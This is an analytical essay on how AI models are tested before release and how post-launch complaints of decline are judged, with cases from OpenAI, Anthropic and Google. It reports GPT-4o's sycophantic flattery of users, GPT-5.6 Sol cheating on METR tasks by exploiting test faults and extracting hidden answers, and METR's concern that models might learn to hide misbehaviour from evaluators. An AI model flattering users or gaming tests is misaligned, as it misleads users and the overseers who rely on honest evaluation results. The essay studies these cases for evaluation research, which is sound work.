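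METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at a whole company rather than individual developers. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with results ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. This is strong evidence that AI is useful to the people building it, but a company can improve its models twice as fast without each developer finishing tasks in half the time.

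## Short tests before a model's release

The developers in METR's first trial each completed about 15 tasks without noticing that AI was slowing them down. Pre-release testers often have only a few days with a new model, and their judgments can affect whether a company releases it to hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI has described one such decision in detail because it turned out to be wrong.

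### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new, sycophantic version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened and why the company's tests didn't prevent it.

OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several scoring methods called reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

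This can happen even if the scores from each signal stay the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 6, while their scores based on users' clicks are 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6, but if it counts for only half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5.

OpenAI then ran offline tests on the update, using fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product among real users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy.

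The company also had experienced staff talk to the model, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over their impression.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

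### What a longer test might have found

The A/B test and the launch led to opposite verdicts on the same model. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user can click thumbs-up a few seconds after reading an answer, and that rating doesn't record how the advice turns out. Someone who asks whether to leave a job and open a restaurant may give the model's encouragement a thumbs-up and regret the decision six months later.

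The incident may have been a novelty effect, in which flattery pleases people at first and then annoys them, but neither of OpenAI's accounts includes ratings from the same users over time. The response to the update could also have turned negative without anyone changing their mind. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If just 1% of them disliked the new version from the start, that would be five million people, many of them able to post their conversations online. In an A/B test with 10,000 users, the same 1% would be 100 people, whose complaints would barely affect the average.

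A longer A/B test might even have made the update look better. The new version won its A/B test because users came back more often, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. Return visits take longer to observe than thumbs-up ratings, but people can come back to a chatbot because it agrees with them, too. In the Google DeepMind trial of relationship advice, users' ratings of the chatbot rose over five days, but it is not known whether the advice was good enough to justify those ratings.

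OpenAI said it would change how it collects feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether this helps depends on what the company measures. Asking people a month later whether the model's advice turned out well would reveal some of the harm from flattery, but counting how often they return might not.

The company also added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said that behaviour problems could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. Volunteers could use an update for longer than participants in a quick A/B test, though people who sign up to test a chatbot probably already like using one.

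### How much weight a tester's hunch deserves

OpenAI says that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, gives a different account. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone called the new version too "sycophantic" and warned against releasing it, but management approved it anyway, according to The Decoder's summary.

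Both accounts could be partly true if different testers noticed different things, or if "sycophantic" reached the managers as a complaint about tone. The difference matters because a named fault is much easier to check. A tester who suspects flattery can show the model 50 bad business plans and count how many it praises. A feeling that something is off is hard to turn into a test, and the tester may eventually stop believing it. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) writes that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with a strange model, and that testers can end up trying to convince themselves that it is good or bad.

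Lambert thinks that researchers naturally trust measurements over gut feelings, and that a company with hundreds of measurements can forget they are incomplete. He quotes Amazon founder Jeff Bezos as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right.

The GPT-4o incident can't show how often such hunches are right, because that also depends on how often testers had them about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT by then, but it doesn't say how many of them had seemed off to testers. The ignored warning about the April update is well known because the launch failed. If testers had disliked a harmless update, the public would probably never have heard about it.

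A tester's hunch that an update is bad can justify more testing, even if such hunches are usually wrong. Suppose testers object to ten updates, only one of which is bad, and each objection delays a launch by a week while staff look for the fault. If a week is enough to find the fault, and a bad launch does as much harm as 20 weeks of delay, the ten delays together do half as much harm as the bad launch they prevent.

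OpenAI's internal experts may have noticed a problem because they spend a lot of time with each new model and so knew what earlier versions were like. But they had also studied the company's rules for model behavior, which discouraged sycophancy. Nobody compared them with equally trained people who had never used the older versions, so the effect of exposure can't be separated from the effect of training.

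### How long outside testers get

Companies also let outside organisations test some models before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) lists the testing periods that developers and testers had disclosed up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 compiled most of the list, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so individual entries may contain mistakes. The list also omits the many models for which nobody published a testing period. METR (2026) reports having had 10 business days with a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

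| Model | Date | Tester | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
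| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI states that evaluators should generally have at least 20 business days to test a model, a period it considers appropriate for most kinds of serious risk and most evaluation methods. Among the models discussed here, only GPT-5 came close to that standard. METR received a first version of the model four weeks before release, though the testing took three weeks.

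Testers may spend less time with a model than the length of the testing window suggests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming. Testers may also receive an early version that differs from the one the public gets. But several people can work in parallel and automated tests can run overnight, so a short window doesn't always mean little testing.

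Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. The model came out on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to quickly find an upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5 could do, using 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. METR couldn't establish the upper limit, and said that doing so by testing alone would require building more hard tasks. It still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because information from Anthropic and the trend across earlier models suggested an ordinary improvement.

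A short testing period can make outside testers depend on the company whose model they are testing. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on what METR knew about earlier models, and used its own tests as a supplement. Anthropic's information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. This is a reasonable way to use two weeks, but if the company has misjudged its model, testers who start from its information may repeat the mistake.

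The same difficulty limits how much a company can claim from an outside test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model is far from able to replace the company's researchers, and adds that external testing produced consistent findings. METR (2026) had the model for 10 business days and used five tasks. It called its evaluation preliminary and said the work wasn't meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. The agreement is some evidence that Anthropic was right, but much less than a long independent search would have provided.

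Testers need more access and information as well as more time. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say that limited access to the model, limited information and lack of time can all make evaluations less rigorous. After its test of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) referred readers to its later assessment of Anthropic, which used far more internal information. METR says that even then, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain.

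### Why a short search gives a lower bound

If a tester sees a model solve a problem, the model can solve it. If the model fails, the tester has learned only that it failed with those instructions, those tools and that amount of computing. Let C(s) be the model's score with a particular setup *s*. Testers who try several setups and report the best result have found

max C(s) over the setups they tried ≤ max C(s) over all possible setups.

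Apart from chance variation in the scores, the best score from a short test is a lower bound on what the model can do, because trying another setup can raise the best score but never lower it.

A longer test could reveal a dangerous ability that a short one misses. Suppose a model has such an ability, and each hour of testing has an independent 1% chance of revealing it. A tester working eight-hour days would have a 79% chance of missing it after three days, 45% after 10 days and 20% after 20 days. Real testing is less regular. Testers may find little in the first days because they are still learning how the model responds to instructions, and then find a great deal after one good idea. Or they may find the obvious faults on the first morning and very little afterwards.

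The access periods can't show which pattern is more common, because they involve different models, teams and kinds of test, and come without a count of what testers had found by the second or tenth day. To measure the effect of time, researchers would need to give similar teams the same model for different periods, or at least record when testers made each finding.

The evidence that the setup matters is much stronger. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, gave GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 70.3% on its standard setup, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 review of the model. The model scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, a result that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports. An evaluator's prediction of 85% would have been about 15 points too high for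 the standard setup and 15 points too low for the adapted one.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference using the previous model. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps its private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The first row of the table below shows the model's score with no extra reasoning, and the other rows show its scores with increasing amounts of it.

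| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A tester with time for only one run on the standard setup could have reported anything from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the choice of effort. With the adapted setup, that choice hardly mattered. The best adapted run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run, so spending more wouldn't have made up for using the standard setup.

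ARC Prize uses a standard setup to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and because it thinks a truly general AI should succeed under them. The adapted score measures how well a model works with the features its developer built for it. Someone who wants to know what users will be able to do with the model after release needs the adapted score.

Finding the better setup took work even for people who knew the model well. OpenAI's researchers were puzzled when an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that they examined its attempts and found that the setup discarded its earlier reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. The setup also deleted the oldest moves as the record grew. Changing both settings raised its score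 on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra confirm that these settings make a large difference.

Testers also have to learn a model's habits. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same kind of setup. The model sometimes exploited faults in the test or extracted hidden information about the answer.

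| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The lowest estimate counts every task the model cheated on as a failure, although the model might have solved some of them honestly if it had tried. The highest counts those tasks as successes, so it isn't a lower bound on the model's ability. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement. A tester who hadn't noticed the cheating would have reported the highest one.

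Building a suitable test can take far longer than any access period in the table. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts working with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing models' hacking ability. GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 attempts, the fastest in five hours and 18 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. AISI has also said that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

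A short period of access matters less when testers have built a good test beforehand. It also matters less when the model succeeds, since a few hours were enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve Zero Energy. Failure is harder to interpret, because the testers can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or their setup was inadequate.

### When testers know the older models too well

Testers who prepare have usually practiced on older models. This saves time because they know which instructions work and where to look for faults, but they may look mainly for faults they already know and miss new ones.

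Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 shows why checking for old faults is still useful. The company had decided that certain weaknesses in Claude Mythos 5.1 kept it below a threshold for helping to create new biological and chemical weapons, and it found that Opus 5.5 hadn't improved on several of them. If those weaknesses do prevent a model from giving such help, finding them again is good evidence about the new model. But checking for an older model's weaknesses won't reveal any that only the new model has.

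Comparing a new model with its predecessor can also hide a fault that both share. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o, it went back to a version from March that also had sycophancy problems, according to The Decoder. Testers who had grown used to that version might have accepted some flattery as normal and noticed only the increase.

Testers who look for an older model's obvious cheating and find none in a newer model may also wrongly conclude that the problem has gone. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks even a careful traditional test before release can't determine whether they have, because that would require deep access to the company's internal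 systems.

Experience with older models shapes what testers expect a new model to be able to do, as well as how they look for faults. AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for some time, but the new models solved it on the first attempt. The institute discovered its mistake immediately because it had a test that could reveal it. If its staff had chosen tests based on their expectations, they might have skipped the hardest one.

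None of these cases measures how often experienced testers miss new faults, or whether newcomers would catch them. To find out, researchers could plant both familiar and new faults in a model, then give it to people who had spent months with its predecessor and to equally skilled people who hadn't. If the newcomers found more of the new faults and fewer of the familiar ones, companies would have good reason to put both kinds of people on a team or to rotate testers between models. Without such a comparison, a company can't tell whether its most experienced testers are the best ones for a new model. Whoever does the testing, some faults will appear only after launch, when millions of people use the model for things no tester thought to try.

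## Complaints that a model has got worse after launch

Users are often the first to complain when a fault gets past the testers, but they also complain when nothing has broken. People who praised a model on its first day may write three weeks later that it has become lazy or stupid, and the developer then has to work out whether the model or its users have changed.

When users complain that a model has got worse, the developer may have replaced it with a new version or changed the software around it, such as its standing instructions, its default settings or the way it stores a long conversation. Or the product may be unchanged, and users may have seen more failures, moved on to harder tasks or lost their first enthusiasm. A better rival may also have come out since.

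Chance alone can leave many users disappointed. If a model succeeds on a random 70% of tasks, some new users will see it get their first six right. Nearly nine in ten of them will see at least one failure in their next six tasks, and may think the model has got worse. Others will have a bad start, but some of them will stop using the model before their results improve.

The timing of complaints can help separate these explanations. A change in the software should affect newcomers and long-term users on the same date, whereas fading enthusiasm should depend on when each person started using the model. People who complain online rarely mention when they started.

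### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, and by the summer many users were saying it had got worse. On 13 July Peter Welinder, then OpenAI's vice president of product, replied on Twitter that the company had made each new version smarter than the last. He hypothesized that people who use a model more heavily start to notice faults they had missed.

A few days later Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, released *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The March version correctly judged whether a number was prime 97.6% of the time, and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

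The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* that every number in the test was prime. They tried other numbers and concluded that the March version had mostly been answering "prime" and the June version "not prime", whatever the number. The programs had failed largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Those marks stop code from running unless removed, but they don't make it wrong, and the study hadn't checked whether it was correct.

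Chen and colleagues later repeated the prime test with both prime and composite numbers and still found a drop, from 84% in March to 51% in June. The March score is too high for a model that gives the same answer for every number, so the objection doesn't explain the whole result. The researchers attributed the drop partly to the June version being less likely to work step by step when asked to.

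Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that a change in behaviour isn't the same as a loss of capability. The June version might have done as well as the March one with a different prompt. They acknowledged that this is little help to someone whose prompt worked in May and fails in July. So the new version could have been more capable, as Welinder said, and still have given users worse results, as they said. Nobody tested Welinder's hypothesis about heavy users.

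### Three changes to Claude Code

The complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in spring 2026 have a much clearer explanation. Claude Code reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune on 14 April, reported that heavy users said it ignored instructions, took bad shortcuts and made more mistakes on complicated work. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning because users had said the model consumed too much. He denied that the company had deliberately weakened the model.

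On 23 April the company went further. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Began | Ended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
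| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic made the first change because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Its own tests had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. So users who said Claude Code felt less intelligent had noticed a drop that Anthropic had already measured and accepted. Users could switch back to high effort, but most stayed on the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The change therefore lowered the model's score with the setup most people used, although its best possible score stayed the same.

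The second change introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the reasons for earlier edits remain available to the model. Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour by clearing old reasoning once, when the user returned. The bug caused the software to clear it again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Anthropic thinks the bug also made some users reach their usage limits unusually fast.

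For the third change, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final reply. It had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

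Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but had trouble telling them apart from the usual variation in feedback. The three changes started and stopped at different times and reached different users, so two programmers could have disagreed about whether Claude Code had got worse and both been right. The first two changes overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and none was active from 10 to 16 April.

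Many of Anthropic's staff used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. An internal experiment with message queues made the deletion bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how the software displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples.

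Simon Willison, the programmer who had questioned METR's first trial, agreed that the complaints had a real basis and that the models weren't the cause. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a short comment on Anthropic's article of the same name, Willison (2026) mentions that he had 11 sessions open at the time. He often leaves a session for an hour or even a day, and estimates that he spends more time in these old sessions than in new ones. Anthropic had treated such sessions as rare. Heavy users like Willison did see more faults, as Welinder's hypothesis would predict, but in this case partly because their way of working triggered a real bug.

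InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says that the changes did not alter the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. However, not everyone was comparing the same model throughout. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, the day of the third change, so some users got a new model and a harmful instruction at once.

### What the users' own evidence showed

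The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to InfoQ, she analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (individual actions by the model, such as opening a file). She found that in late February and early March, Claude went from reading several files before making a change to editing almost at once.

Cherny objected that she had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had stopped showing users the model's full reasoning, which would make it look as if the model was reasoning less. This is a fair objection to her figures on the depth of Claude's thinking, but it doesn't explain why the model opened fewer files, which the logs record separately. Her tasks could have changed too. Some of the decline she described began before 4 March, so the three changes can't account for all of it.

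Other complaints are harder to match with a cause. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that Claude Code had been sloppy for two weeks even though he had set its effort to the maximum. The lower default effort setting can't explain that, but the deletion bug might if he had been returning to old sessions.

Outside measurements are weaker evidence of a decline than they seem. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the head of the security firm TrustedSec, who said his team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks the team compared. The same article cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. These figures compare two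 models and barely differ, so they are not evidence that Claude Code declined in March.

Fixing the faults didn't end the complaints. After Anthropic explained them, one user told the company that Claude Code had been barely usable for the past couple of days, a period after the last of the three fixes. InfoQ describes another user who reported that the instructions to write less were still there after Anthropic said it had removed them, and who got better results by adding software to counteract them. InfoQ takes this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the evidence is one person's judgment of a remedy they built themselves. The remaining complaints could reflect a fourth fault, or distrust among users who had learned to suspect a fault behind every mistake.

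The first public responses probably made that distrust worse. Nolan writes that Anthropic initially implied that nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame. Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at Sully.ai, complained that people had defended Claude Code so firmly that users started to doubt the quality of their own work. A developer who tells users they are only noticing old faults may discourage some of them from reporting new ones.

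### How much a surge of complaints proves

Bayes' rule shows how far a surge of complaints should change a developer's mind. Suppose a product has a real new fault in 20% of months. Complaints surge in 80% of the months with a fault, but also in 40% of the months without one, because of bad luck, harder tasks or fading enthusiasm. These numbers are only illustrative. The probability of a fault, given a surge, is

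P(fault | surge) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 / 0.48 = 1/3.

In 100 such months there would be 48 surges, 16 of them caused by a real fault. A developer who dismissed every surge would be right two times in three but ignore 16 of the 20 faults.

Complaints that a model has got worse aren't independent evidence, because people read one another's posts. Someone who has just seen a thread saying a model has got worse is more likely to blame the model for the next mistake. If most of a thousand complaints came from one popular thread, they may add little evidence beyond the first few.

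Suppose the developer's staff then try to reproduce the problem and can't. If they use a different build from the public, as many at Anthropic did, they might fail to reproduce it in 60% of the surges in complaints that have a real fault behind them and 90% of those that don't. Their failure would lower the odds of a fault from 1:2 to 1:3, or the probability from 33% to 25%. If staff used exactly the same build as customers, they might miss only 10% of real faults, and the same failure would lower the probability to about 5%. Anthropic has said that more of its staff will now use the public build.

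A reproducible example raises the probability of a real fault much more. A user might post a saved task that Claude Code completed in February, with the settings and files. Other people might then run it several times on both versions and find that the old one usually succeeds and the new one usually fails. If such an example turns up in 50% of complaint surges with a real fault and only 5% of the others, it multiplies the odds by ten. The probability rises from 33% to 83%, or from 25% to 77% if staff had already tried and failed to reproduce the problem.

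Rerunning the task is essential to checking a complaint that a model has got worse, because a streak of failures can happen by chance. A model that succeeds at a task 70% of the time will fail it five times in a row about once in 400 tries. Among 10,000 users who each try the task five times, about 24 would see that happen and could post a convincing record of a decline that never took place. If others rerun the task, the model will still succeed about 70% of the time.

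A confirmed example shows that something has changed, but the change may be too small to explain the complaints. A developer that looks hard enough at complicated software will nearly always find some fault.

### Small faults in Codex

In autumn 2025, complaints grew about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex. Neither the team's own use nor its main product figures showed a problem, but OpenAI still moved all its staff to the setup customers had and gave a group of engineers a week to think of possible causes and test them one by one. Thibault "Tibo" Sottiaux, the head of Codex, reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) that the engineers found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

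They did find several small problems. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. A bug occasionally made the model switch languages mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so it couldn't have caused most of the complaints.

Some of the problems came from how people were using Codex. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to read at once, Codex has the model summarise it and continue from the summary. A growing share of sessions relied on these summaries, and tests confirmed that results got worse with each summary. Users were also connecting Codex to more outside tools. Someone whose projects had grown over the summer could therefore have got worse results in October from the same model. But the number of turns in a typical session stayed fairly steady, which is some evidence against a general move to bigger jobs.

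One complaint, that tasks were taking longer, turned out to be right even though OpenAI's records showed the system responding faster than before. In a few of the reported sessions, the engineers saw the model retrying a step and waiting longer each time, so the whole task could be slow even when each response was quick.

Sottiaux faced similar complaints about GPT-5.5 in May 2026. aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* quotes him saying the team had found and fixed two issues that "could explain" the decline in Codex. That wording leaves open how much of the decline the two issues explained.

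### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

Praise for GPT-6 Astra turned into complaints within days of its launch. On 12 September Sottiaux announced three causes, according to the Chinese portal Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026). An optional experiment in managing long conversations could make the model stop early or reply to old messages. Some badly configured servers measurably lowered quality for the small share of requests they handled. And some "skills", which are saved instructions for particular kinds of task, activated too often or kept the model from checking its work, because people had written them for earlier models.

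OpenAI roughly estimated that the experiment affected 4,000 to 5,000 users. Codex had 4 million active users in April, according to Nolan, so about one in a thousand were affected, or a smaller share if Codex had grown since. That is too few to explain a decline felt by most users. OpenAI gave no such estimate for the other two causes.

The problem with skills resembles the one in 2023, when prompts that worked with one version of GPT-4 failed with the next. A user who keeps the same instructions can get worse results from a more capable model. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* therefore advises developers to revisit theirs.

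Three days after Sottiaux's announcement, *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a user-uploaded article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), reported that a new update had helped but hadn't fully fixed the trouble. It also repeated claims that OpenAI was sending some Chinese-language users to a weaker model, and recommended a web page for checking this. The page has the model generate random numbers, since each model tends to favour its own patterns. If the test works, it could reveal that a user is talking to a different model, but not that Astra itself is giving worse results because of faults like the ones OpenAI had announced. By OpenAI's own account, Astra had at least three real problems. The sources don't establish that OpenAI secretly swapped models, or how much of the disappointment the three problems caused.

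Some people were disappointed without thinking that anything had broken. In jmduke's *its just a model*, the owner of a small business describes wonder followed by disillusion with Claude Fable, and a similar experience with Astra. He still thinks Astra is very good at many things, but finds it increasingly competent at tasks that faster, cheaper models could already do. This is close to a pure novelty effect, and a less careful writer might have said the model had got worse.

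### The Android Authority poll on Gemini

In autumn 2026 the technology site Android Authority asked its readers whether Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. Of the more than 1,200 who voted, over 60% said yes, just under 20% said no, 14.6% weren't sure and 5.6% didn't use it (Walker, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, 3 November 2026). Almost 65% of those who used it thought it had got worse.

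The readers chose whether to vote, and people with a complaint had more reason to. Suppose only 20% of the site's Gemini users thought it had got worse, but they were seven times as likely to vote as everyone else. They would cast seven votes for every four from the others, or 64% of the total. Collecting more votes in the same way wouldn't correct this bias.

The question also asked only whether Gemini had got worse. The reported answers include no option for "it has got better", so a reader who thought Gemini had improved would have had to vote no, along with those who had noticed no change. Walker interprets the "not sure" votes as a sign that there was no perceptible change, but some of those readers may not have used Gemini for long enough to tell.

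A complaint that a model has got worse may be about the product around it. After OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and a product called ChatGPT Work, it promised to restore missing sidebar features and make usage figures clearer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it didn't get everything quite right with ChatGPT Work launch*. A user annoyed about the sidebar could truthfully say that the product had got worse without having any opinion about the model's capability.

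One of Walker's readers last thought Gemini was good and competitive in December 2025 and now finds Claude Code "miles ahead" of it. A model that stays the same will look worse to someone who uses a better one every day at work. Another reader estimated that Gemini's answers had become about a fifth as comprehensive as before. Unlike a vote, that estimate could be checked by anyone who had kept some of the old questions and answers. Ideally, they would ask each question several times and have judges compare the answers without knowing which were new.

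## How people supervise coding agents as they gain experience

Programmers who use a coding agent have to decide how closely to watch it. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. Users could turn off these requests, and they could interrupt the agent while it worked. How people use these two controls shows how much they rely on the agent.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

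Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

The second measure is the share of turns that users interrupt. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Both measures cover interactive sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

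Experienced users checked fewer actions in advance but stopped the agent more often. Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company argues that overseers need to be able to intervene when it matters, and advises against rules requiring people to approve every action.

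Other research supports this reading. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers start overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the work, and continue when they verify the results. Someone who limits which files an agent can touch, then tests its code, may control it well without approving each step. Anthropic found that in ordinary conversations with Claude, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks and more likely to work back and forth with Claude.

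The other reading is that users have become complacent and stopped checking because they haven't noticed anything going wrong. The rise in interruptions seems to count against this, but people also interrupt for reasons other than correcting mistakes. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

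Longer turns also give users more chances to interrupt, so an experienced user can interrupt a larger share of turns than a newcomer while interrupting less often per action. Suppose a newcomer's turns contain five actions each and an experienced user's contain twelve. If the newcomer interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user interrupts 9%, the newcomer averages one interruption per 100 actions and the experienced user averages 0.75.

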